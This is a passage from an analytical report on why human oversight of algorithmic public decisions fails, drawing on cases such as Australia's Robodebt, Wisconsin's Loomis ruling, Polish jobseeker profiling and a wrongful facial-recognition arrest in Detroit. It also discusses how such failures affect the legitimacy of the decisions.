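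The override rate may also miss some corrections. An adviser who knew which answers led to which category could have recorded the ones that produced the result he wanted, as an Australian assessor might, and avoided both the paperwork and his manager. But an adviser could use the same method to keep a difficult client out of an expensive programme, and nobody reading the file could tell which he had done.

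In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on profiling should have been in an act of parliament rather than a ministerial regulation, and the government ended the scheme the following year. The case concerned the legal basis for the profiling, and the Tribunal did not decide how much freedom an adviser needs for his involvement to count as human oversight.

### Loyalty to the employer

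An overseer may also weigh how a correction would harm her organisation. In 2025, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested human oversight with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. They made hiring or lending decisions using an AI system's recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed participants who volunteered, and held workshops with them and with outside experts.

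The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still influenced what they chose. In the interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

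The main result does not show that incentives were to blame. People will follow both systems equally often whether they fail to notice discrimination or notice it and do not care. Bias is hard to detect one application at a time, since each recommendation may seem reasonable and the pattern appears only across many. The interviews are better evidence of divided loyalty, but they come from volunteers describing their own reasons.

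Public bodies should be cautious about applying these findings to themselves. The findings are most relevant to their recruitment, which resembles private hiring. A benefits officer makes no profit for her employer by refusing a claim, and the law requires her to treat people equally and decide by the statutory criteria. But she may know that her agency is over budget or that ministers have promised to reduce fraud, and a short experiment cannot reproduce the effect of working under such pressure for years. Loyalty can also affect an agency as a whole. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which followed an investigation of one man's complaint, explains why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

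### Time, protection and equal justification

An authority that wants its reviewers to correct more errors can give them more time, protect them from blame for honest mistakes, require the same justification for agreeing with the system as for disagreeing, or hold them responsible for errors they accept. The table applies each change to the reviewer in the example, who starts with a credit of 2, an effort of 1 and a blame of 3. The numbers are invented, so only the direction and rough size of the changes matter.

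| Arrangement | Change to the model | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|---|
| Original office | None | 80% |
| More time for each case | Effort of overriding falls to 0.5 | 70% |
| Protected overrides | Blame for a wrong override falls to 1 | 67% |
| Equal justification | Accepting also takes an effort of 1 | 60% |
| Equal blame | Accepting an error also brings blame of 3 | 50% |
| Protected overrides and equal justification | Both changes | 33% |

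More time helps least when a reviewer is afraid of being blamed, because it does not remove that fear. It helps much more when the day's caseload leaves no time for overrides. An authority can test this cheaply by reducing the caseload in one team and comparing its corrections with those of another. However, a reviewer who has come to trust the system may use the extra time to finish early instead of checking files more carefully.

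A rule protecting Polish advisers from blame would have helped them only if it had also bound their managers. Such a rule also needs limits, because if it covered every override, it would protect officials who overrode the system out of prejudice. An agency could protect overrides made in good faith and for a recorded reason, and still audit them for accuracy and for differences between groups. Holding reviewers responsible for errors they accept is a stronger measure, but it is unfair if they had no time to find the error, and it may lead to defensive overrides like those seen in bail courts.

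Equal justification removes the penalty for disagreeing, but the time it takes depends on how much explanation the agency requires. A reviewer with 60 files and 420 minutes cannot write for 20 minutes about each. If every decision needed two minutes of explanation, whether she agreed or not, her reading and writing would exactly fill the day, and she could override every output she thought was wrong. The explanation would have to mention something specific to the case, such as the dates on the payslips, because otherwise staff would soon paste in the same sentence every time.

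Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline needed a supervisor's approval to leave a highest-risk report uninvestigated, but not to investigate a family with a low score. They were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The approval rule may have discouraged them from overriding high scores, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared for scores below the level where the rule applied. Fear of missing an abused child probably mattered as well.

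All these measures lead to more overrides, and some of the extra ones will be wrong. If a reviewer judges her confidence accurately and overrides the system even when she is only 33% sure she is right, about two out of three of her least certain overrides will be wrong. That is acceptable when the system's mistake would make someone lose her home and the reviewer's would make the agency overpay slightly, but not when an override would take away someone's liberty. An authority could make it easy to override in the claimant's favour and require a second opinion for overrides against her, which would be simpler than trying to find one level of caution that suits every decision.

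None of this would help Australia's aged-care assessors as long as the law prevents them from changing a funding level. If Parliament gives them that power, how often they use it will depend on how much work the procedure takes. An assessor who must fill in a long referral, wait for a distant official and explain herself to a contract manager may leave a level she considers wrong unchanged because the error seems too small to justify the effort.

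## Failures of auditors, appeal bodies and regulators

When a caseworker cannot or will not correct a wrong refusal, the claimant has to rely on second-order oversight, such as an appeal, an audit or an ombudsman's investigation. Like front-line officials, second-order overseers can lack competence or power, or have the wrong incentives. They also see only the decisions that somebody brings to them or that they select, and they depend on the caseworker's records.

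### How few errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. If 5% of the people affected by those errors appeal, the tribunal hears 25 cases. If 60% of those appeals succeed, it corrects 15 errors and the other 485 remain. Even a tribunal that never made a mistake would correct only 25. If clearer letters persuaded 20% of the people affected to appeal, a tribunal with the same 60% success rate would correct 60 errors, so the clarity of the agency's letters may matter more than the quality of the judges.

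Appeal statistics are a poor guide to how often an agency is wrong. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. If 5% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 1% of those with correct decisions do, the tribunal hears 120 appeals. Suppose it allows 15 of the 25 appeals against wrong decisions and rejects all the others. The agency can then truthfully say that about 1% of people appeal and that seven out of eight appeals fail, although one in 20 of its decisions is wrong. If only people with wrong decisions had appealed, the agency would have lost 60% of its appeals.

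People who appeal may also have different problems from people who do not. Suppose one fault in the program causes 250 of the errors and affects people who are used to official letters, 9% of whom appeal. Another fault causes the other 250 and affects recent migrants, 1% of whom appeal. The average is still 5%, but about nine in ten appeals concern the first fault. An agency that fixed only the faults it found through lost appeals might never discover the second one.

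Chatbots make complaints much easier to write. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, says in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* that her office has contacted other EU complaints bodies to discuss the effects of generative AI. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Easier complaints may help people who would never have appealed on their own, but only if someone has time to hear them. The table shows what could happen if appeals tripled among people with wrong decisions and rose fivefold among people with correct ones, and the tribunal could hear only 200 cases, chosen at random.

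| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 25 | 75 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 95 | 475 |
| Appeals heard | 120 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 16 |

### What a sample of files can show

An audit does not depend on anyone complaining. If 5% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen files is almost certain to find an error, because the chance that all 100 are correct is about 0.6% (0.95^100). In about 93% of such samples, she will find between two and nine errors, which is enough to show that the agency has a problem but leaves its size uncertain. She will also correct only about five cases, unless the agency then searches its records for similar ones.

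A random sample can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose the program wrongly refuses all 50 claimants whose employer changed its name during the year, because it counts their salary twice. There is about a 60% chance that the auditor's sample of 100 files will include none of them. She would need to check about 580 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if she found one, she might mistake it for an isolated error.

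The auditor could do better by grouping the files and sampling each group separately, but only if she suspected that a change in the employer's name mattered and the files recorded it. She could learn where to look from an appeal by just one of the 50. Appeals and audits therefore work better together than either does alone, provided that the auditor receives the tribunal's rulings.

### Files with nothing to review

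An auditor who finds a wrong refusal needs to know how it happened. For a housing-benefit claim, that means knowing which income figures the program used, what score and explanation it displayed, which version was running, and what the caseworker decided and why. If the file contains only the payslips and the refusal letter, she can see that the refusal was wrong, but she cannot tell whether the caseworker never opened the payslips or noticed the mistake and let it through. She therefore does not know whether to recommend training, more time or something else.

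Officials commonly have to explain why they depart from a system's advice but not why they follow it. If they override 3% of 10,000 outputs and explain only those decisions, the other 9,700 files will contain nothing about the official's own judgement. In any of these files, the official may have approved an error without reading anything. Requiring officials to explain their decisions whether or not they follow the advice would give later reviewers reasoning to check.

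Rerunning a system cannot always replace a record of its output. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Over five runs with the same instructions and settings, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once. An auditor who reran a system like this might get a different answer from the one the official saw. Records are also easily lost. Yorke tested 17 setups in April 2026, but somebody deleted the cloud environment that held the raw outputs, and she could analyse only the eight setups for which the labels and scores survived.

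Sometimes a file does not show that anyone used AI. In October 2025 a Polish company complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about an agency that had evaluated its bid for innovation funding. According to the Ombudsman's record of the case, the company was concerned that the agency's outside experts had used AI systems in a way that made the evaluation unfair. The Ombudsman found no grounds to investigate the evaluation of this bid, but she pursued the wider issue. In a February 2026 letter, she asked how the agency or the European Commission had assessed the risks and opportunities of evaluators using such systems (Anjinho, 2026).

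On 30 October the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to keep better records of evaluators' AI use (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). Without such records, a rejected applicant has little hope of finding out whether an expert read the proposal or only a chatbot's summary of it, and the agency may not know either. Better records would still not show that a particular evaluation was fair.

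### Auditors without the skill, access or independence

An auditor who lacks statistical training may accept a figure that is correct but misleading. In Yorke's experiment, the model's main setup agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When she kept only the questions on which all eight setups gave the same answer, agreement with the coders rose to 79.0%. The model's answers had not changed, but she had dropped about a quarter of the questions, which tended to be the harder ones. An agency could truthfully report the 79%, and an auditor would have to know to ask which questions it had left out.

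A promise of human review can be equally hard to interpret, because two agencies with the same written policy could do very different amounts of checking. Yorke applied one rule to all eight setups, requiring a person to check any output with a score below 0.99. The share of outputs sent for checking ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, partly because the score did not always measure confidence in the final answer.

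Official standards often do not settle these questions. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about methods and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. Some of this freedom is justified, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting letters would be far too high for stopping benefits. But an auditor may then be checking a system against a standard that the audited organisation chose. To judge whether that standard was reasonable, the auditor needs the test data as well as the agency's summary.

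Auditors with skill and access may still hesitate to criticise a client they want to work for again. Suppose future contracts are worth €400,000 to an audit firm, and a critical report would cut its chance of winning them from 90% to 40%. The report would then cost the firm €200,000 on average. If the firm hides the problem instead, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing €1 million through damage to its reputation, an average cost of €100,000. The firm therefore has a financial reason to soften its report unless the chance of exposure rises above 20%.

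An auditor can go easy on a client without being bribed. The auditor might describe a serious fault as "an area for improvement", or the client might write the terms of reference to exclude awkward questions. Besides rotating auditors, an authority could publish the full report and the test data so that other experts could expose what the auditor left out.

### Regulators with limited powers

Someone in Britain who loses a benefit because of a faulty data match might ask a tribunal to restore the money, the data-protection regulator to look into the matching and an ombudsman to investigate any delay. Each would deal with part of the problem, but none would necessarily find out whether the program had made the same mistake about thousands of other people.

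In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called British law on AI "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body co-ordinates their work, so some people who are harmed cannot obtain redress. It also criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. A council could be held liable for a program that its supplier will not let it examine, and a regulator investigating the council might not learn anything more about the program.

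The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, with strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights. This would help where no regulator currently has the necessary powers. It would also be reasonable to rely on existing bodies instead, because they already know their fields and a new regulator would take years to learn how housing benefit or child protection works. The committee drew mostly on witnesses and written submissions, which are good evidence of gaps in the law but do not show how many people those gaps have affected. Clear jurisdiction also does not guarantee effective oversight. In Australia, an unlawful debt program continued for years even though both a tribunal and an ombudsman had authority to examine it.

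### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Robodebt, a program for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, began with pilots in 2015 and continued in various forms for more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how it came about and why nobody stopped it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the inquiry's findings.

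The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared the income people declared with tax records. Staff manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, and later added more years. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

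Recipients now had to do the checking. A letter told them to go online and explain the mismatch, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had said they needed to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. If people did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or confirmed the annual figure, the program used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the period their employer reported.

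Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If her employer reported the A$13,000 as earnings for the whole year, the program divided it by 26 and assumed that she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If each dollar above A$100 reduced her benefit by 50 cents, she would receive a demand for A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, when she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, but many people on benefits have casual or part-time work. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

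The Robodebt pilots should have alerted the department to the risk of inaccurate debts, since only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. But managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and inaccurate debts counted towards both. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

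The officers who remained could do little about this. A whistleblower said that month that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The ban left the officers without the power to catch errors, and the targets gave their managers the wrong incentives, so almost all of that work fell to second-order overseers such as auditors, appeal bodies and regulators.

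### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the letters did not explain how the department had calculated it. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. About 114 other decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

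In many of these appeals, the tribunal set the person's debt aside. But there were only 431 decisions, and the government eventually repaid about 381,000 people. The tribunal could rule on individual debts but had no power to stop the department from using the same method on other people.

A March 2017 ruling could have ended the program early. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his decision. Its duties as a government litigant required it to tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases, but it did not.

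The department justified its continued use of averaging by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected it. Conflicting rulings are difficult for an agency, but the department could have resolved them by appealing to the tribunal's second tier. It appealed against none of the adverse decisions. First-tier decisions were unpublished, whereas the second tier usually publishes its decisions, and in May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

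The department also had no working system for learning from its tribunal defeats. Its secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account but did not hear about these decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the program. People who asked her team to reconsider a debt therefore relied on reviewers whose manager did not know what the tribunal had said about the method.

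The Administrative Review Council, which monitored the whole system of administrative law, might have noticed the pattern. But the government had adopted Robodebt and withdrawn the council's funding in the same budget, for 2015–16.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

In early 2017, after many complaints and press reports, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation on his own initiative. Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. The department did not at first provide the 2014 warning. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials provided the warning but said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original proposal had already allowed people to correct it.

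The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many technical problems but found that the program calculated accurate debts from the available information and that its rules reflected the law. Officials had considerable influence on the text and helped to shape its conclusions, which went beyond the normal and sensible practice of letting an agency correct factual mistakes in a draft. A former senior official gave evidence that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) says that senior figures in the department "effectively co-wrote" the report.

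Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned the program. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* in The Canberra Times. Without the report, critics could have pointed out that no independent body had approved averaging.

Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. By the end of its own investigation, however, the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice, which plainly conflicted with the 2017 opinion, and had drafted a passage on whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission criticised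 the acting Ombudsman for leaving that passage out and taking none of the available steps to have the question settled. When the office raised the issue again in 2018, Human Services dissuaded it from mentioning legality in its next report.

Private advisers had no more effect. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the program but never took receipt of a critical report the firm had prepared. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the department could not determine benefits by averaging, and nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. A public authority can partly control what its overseers officially know by leaving unfavourable findings in draft.

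### How the courts ended the program

Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned Human Services that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero instead of defending the method, hoping to end the case. An agency can create another selection effect by settling the appeals it expects to lose, so that the courts hear only its stronger cases and the practice continues.

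This time the tactic only delayed matters. The lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared in November that such data could not establish the debt. Ministers stopped raising debts on averaged data alone. After a class action, the government repaid A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

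The court knew little more about averaging than Carney had known 32 months earlier, but its proceedings were public and a ruling would have bound the department in other cases. The government therefore had to find out whether its position was defensible. The remedy also reached people who had never appealed, though for many of them it came years late. The Royal Commission was aware of suicides among people who had received debt notices.

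A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that involve significant points of law or have significant implications for government policy, and must report systemic problems to ministers. It can also compel agencies to attend hearings. Its president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members normally have to consider. The government also revived the Administrative Review Council. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman, and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with any agency under investigation, which would make it easier to see who had influenced a report. The Ombudsman's criticism of Australia's aged-care algorithm in October 2026 was blunter than the 2017 report.

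Kyrou is confident that the tribunal reforms together would have stopped a program like Robodebt, and thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. That is plausible, since publishing the 431 decisions would alone have made them much harder to ignore. But the reforms still depend on people appealing and on the president recognising a pattern in their cases. Kyrou also accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel. An agency that quietly cancels the debt of everyone who appeals can keep collecting from everyone else.

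## What failed oversight does to the legitimacy of public decisions

A public decision is legitimate if the authority is entitled to make it and to have people accept it, whether or not they do. Most of the Australians who received Robodebt demands never went to a tribunal, although the government had no right to the money. Their compliance did not make the debts legitimate, since people may pay an unlawful debt because the letter looks official.

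Surveys and experiments measure public acceptance, often called "perceived legitimacy". Governments need this acceptance because they could not enforce every decision against people who rejected their authority. But claimants rarely see what a caseworker did with their file, so failed oversight can weaken an authority's right to decide while public acceptance stays the same.

### What entitles an authority to decide

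Political scientists often distinguish between input legitimacy (who has a say), throughput legitimacy (how fair the process is) and output legitimacy (how good the results are). *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) uses this division to study attitudes to AI in EU politics. For decisions about individuals, it helps to divide legitimacy further, into six requirements.

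An authority needs lawful power, and the person to whom the law gave that power has to exercise it. If the law lets a caseworker decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, and he approves whatever a supplier's program recommends, the supplier has in effect made a decision that the legislature entrusted to the caseworker. This objection does not apply to every formula. Australia's aged-care rules prescribe most of the criteria for each funding level, so an assessor who cannot depart from the result is not giving away a power that the law gave her. Her lack of power is a separate problem, because it makes the decisions less fair and less accurate.

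The procedure also has to be fair. The claimant needs a chance to put her side and an explanation she can dispute. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human control of AI usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and pays less attention to whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A caseworker who studies every document may be an excellent overseer and still treat the claimant unfairly by never asking about her second job.

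Officials must be competent to do the work the public assigns them, a requirement Laux calls the institutional dimension of legitimacy. On this view, an election gives a government the right to appoint benefit reviewers, but not reviewers who cannot recognise a wrong refusal. Accountability requires someone who had control over the outcome to explain it and face the consequences if it was wrong.

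Democratic authorisation concerns the choice to use a system at all. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that profiling unemployed people needed a basis in an act of parliament, and better-trained advisers would not have solved that problem. Finally, the results have to be acceptable. Every authority makes mistakes, so a single wrong refusal does not make a benefits agency illegitimate, but a high error rate or errors that fall mainly on one ethnic group might.

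| Requirement | Oversight failures that damage it | What second-order correction can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | Lack of power, where the law gave the official a choice; wrong incentives, where he never uses it | The individual decision, if the reviewer can decide the case afresh |
| Fair procedure and reasons | All three, because nobody properly considers the claimant's evidence | The individual decision, through a new hearing and honest reasons |
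| Competent officials | Lack of competence | The individual decision, if the reviewer is competent; the office only through training or a change of staff |
| Accountability | Lack of power, where the official takes the blame; wrong incentives, where nobody admits errors | Much of it, if the inquiry reaches the people who chose the system |
| Democratic authorisation | None directly, although a promise of oversight can discourage debate about the system | Little; a court can stop the system, but only the legislature can authorise it |
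| Acceptable results | All three | Most lost money, but not lost liberty or a separated family |

A tribunal that hears a housing-benefit claim afresh can give the claimant a fully legitimate decision, even if the original refusal was not legitimate. That decision does nothing for people who did not appeal. Their refusals are arguably legitimate too, because they chose not to use their right to appeal. This argument is persuasive if the refusal letter explained the grounds and the claimant had the time and help she needed, but much less so if the letter concealed how the program had calculated her income.

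### Testing the argument from human involvement

Authorities often answer criticism of an automated system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. To show that the decision is legitimate, the argument needs six premises:

1. An official decides the case.
2. The official's own judgement shapes the outcome.
3. The official is competent to judge.
4. The person affected can respond, and receives the real reasons.
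5. Somebody who controlled the outcome answers for it.
6. The authority is entitled to make this kind of decision in this way.

A signature on the file is good evidence that an official decided the case, but weak evidence for the other premises on the list. To test whether the official's judgement shapes the outcome, an authority could give a group of caseworkers 200 old files and change only the score. If 190 decisions changed with the score, the rest of the file would hardly matter.

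Officials can sometimes follow a machine's output without giving up their own judgement. A judge who accepts a DNA result may have excellent reasons to trust the laboratory, and she still decides whether the defendant is guilty. An official who uses a program to add up a claimant's income is in a similar position. But the comparison fails when a program recommends removing a child from home, because the recommendation already contains much of the judgement that the law expects from the official.

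Officials' competence varies from office to office. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline noticed many scores that were too low, while the London police officers accepted most of the facial-recognition matches that identity checks later showed to be false. An authority therefore needs evidence about its own staff and system before it can rely on the staff's competence.

Wrong incentives often lead officials to give false reasons for their decisions. A caseworker who lets a refusal stand because an override would take 20 minutes will still write in the letter that the claimant's income was too high. This hardly matters if her income really was too high, since the law required a refusal anyway. It matters far more where the law leaves him a choice, because the claimant then has a right to his judgement, and he has given her an excuse instead of exercising it.

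Accountability can fail even when the official did his best. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, discussed below, is a contrasting case. Nor can a careful official give the authority a right to act that it lacks. If the law does not allow the police to scan a crowd, checking every match carefully does not make the scan lawful.

Human involvement is therefore not enough to make a decision legitimate, and it is not always necessary. A program that calculates a tax bill from clear statutory rates, explains its calculations and offers prompt correction of errors may meet every requirement without an official reviewing the case.

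### Risk scores and the judge's discretion in Loomis

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a version of the argument from human involvement when it allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* reproduces the judgment. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

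The report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

Loomis argued that this had denied him due process. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not check how it had produced his scores. The scores also described a group rather than him as an individual, and they took his sex into account. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. It expected judges to deal with the problem of group data by using their discretion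 in each case. It compared them to corrections staff, who according to their department should disagree with such a tool about 10% of the time.

The court also required every report containing the scores to carry four warnings: the formula is secret, nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant monitoring. A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much. She cannot tell, for example, whether a Black defendant's score of eight should have been a six, and she cannot examine the formula to find out.

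Under the judgment, the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may be a relevant factor in assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not the determinative one. A factor that is never determinative never changes an outcome. Suppose a judge gives points to each consideration and refuses probation at ten or more. If the offence counts for five, the record for four and the risk score for three, the total is 12 and she refuses. Without the score the total would be nine, so the score determined the result. If the record counted for six, she would have refused with or without the score.

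Green sees a contradiction here. A risk tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. The ruling is less contradictory than he suggests, because it lets judges use the scores for other purposes, such as setting the conditions of supervision or diverting low-scoring defendants from prison. But this means that a defendant can go to prison because his score was too high for diversion, which is hard to distinguish from counting the score as a reason to imprison him.

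The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Nobody can test this, since the judge had already seen them. Green cites experiments in which risk assessments led judges, law students and others to give more weight to risk in simulated decisions, and he argues that people do not notice the change. One member of the Supreme Court wrote separately to stress that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it (opinion reproduced in Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*). ProPublica, in a report carried by Urban Milwaukee (*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*), doubts that judges can follow such instructions in practice.

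Loomis still received more protection than most people who deal with a benefits agency. He had a lawyer, the judge gave reasons in open court, and a higher court examined his complaint in detail. The ruling's weak point is its treatment of the tool's defects. The court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS but left individual judges to deal with them case by case, without the information they would need.

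### False security

Green considers the Loomis ruling an example of a wider problem. He argues that rules requiring human oversight make flawed systems seem safe, so governments adopt systems they ought to improve or reject. By "legitimise" he means making something acceptable to politicians and the public. A rule that does not work cannot legitimise anything in the other sense, that of making it justified.

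Suppose a legislature would accept a program that wrongly refuses up to 5% of eligible claimants. The proposed program wrongly refuses 10%, but the supplier promises that caseworkers will correct 80% of these errors, which would leave 2%. If the caseworkers correct only 20%, the combined system will wrongly refuse 8%. The legislature will have approved a system it would have rejected had it known how the caseworkers would perform.

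Public authorities can also describe a system differently when they promote it than when they defend it. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should receive. Green reports that the service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Both descriptions can be true, but an agency that credits the algorithm for its successes should not be able to blame every failure on the official who followed it.

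Green's evidence for this effect is mainly policy documents and individual cases. These show that governments offer oversight as an answer to criticism, but not that they would have rejected the same systems without it. Loomis is the strongest case, because the court allowed judges to use the scores only if they observed the limits it set.

He also claims, more radically, that even perfect oversight would legitimise unjust systems. If careful officers removed every false match from a facial-recognition system, opponents of mass surveillance would still object to it, but they might find it harder to win the argument because supporters could point to its accuracy. The claim is probably true, but it does not justify tolerating bad oversight. Fair trials also make an unjust criminal law look more respectable, and defendants should still get them. A legislature should instead decide whether it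 wants a system before it considers who will check the outputs, and should not assume that arranging the checks settles whether to have the system.

### The moral crumple zone and the Detroit arrest

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with complex automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When something goes wrong, others may hold the nearest person responsible even though that person had only limited control over the system. Unlike the car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense, according to a description of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

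Green applies a similar idea to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper. A facial-recognition system had wrongly linked him to blurry surveillance pictures of a man suspected of stealing watches from a shop in 2018.

The detective who investigated the theft and the magistrate who issued the warrant could each have stopped the arrest. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. If so, the magistrate's check added little, because it depended on what the detective chose to disclose. The lawsuit also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition and had not trained officers in its dangers. The ACLU,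 a civil-liberties group, brought the case for Williams, but the police have confirmed part of this account. In a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*, they acknowledged that only general policies had applied at the time and that they wrote a specific one afterwards.

The police chief blamed the investigators, although Green reports that he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a tool might still give detectives an occasional useful lead if they looked for independent evidence each time, but those checks would then be almost the only safeguard, and the force's leaders had introduced the tool without specific rules for them. Police data also showed that officers used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects, on whose faces it was known to be less accurate.

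Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this case, because the detective could have looked for other evidence before asking for a warrant. It was reasonable to discipline him, but it was a mistake to treat his failure as the whole explanation. The chief and the suppliers can be held to account without excusing the detective, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. A caseworker whose software restores a refusal every night after he has corrected it would fit the concept much better.

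The lawsuit eventually shifted attention from the detective to the organisation. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the settlement prohibits the police from holding a line-up based solely on a facial-recognition lead. It also requires training, and examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers what might make a search unreliable. This should especially help magistrates, who can now learn about weaknesses that a detective might have left out.

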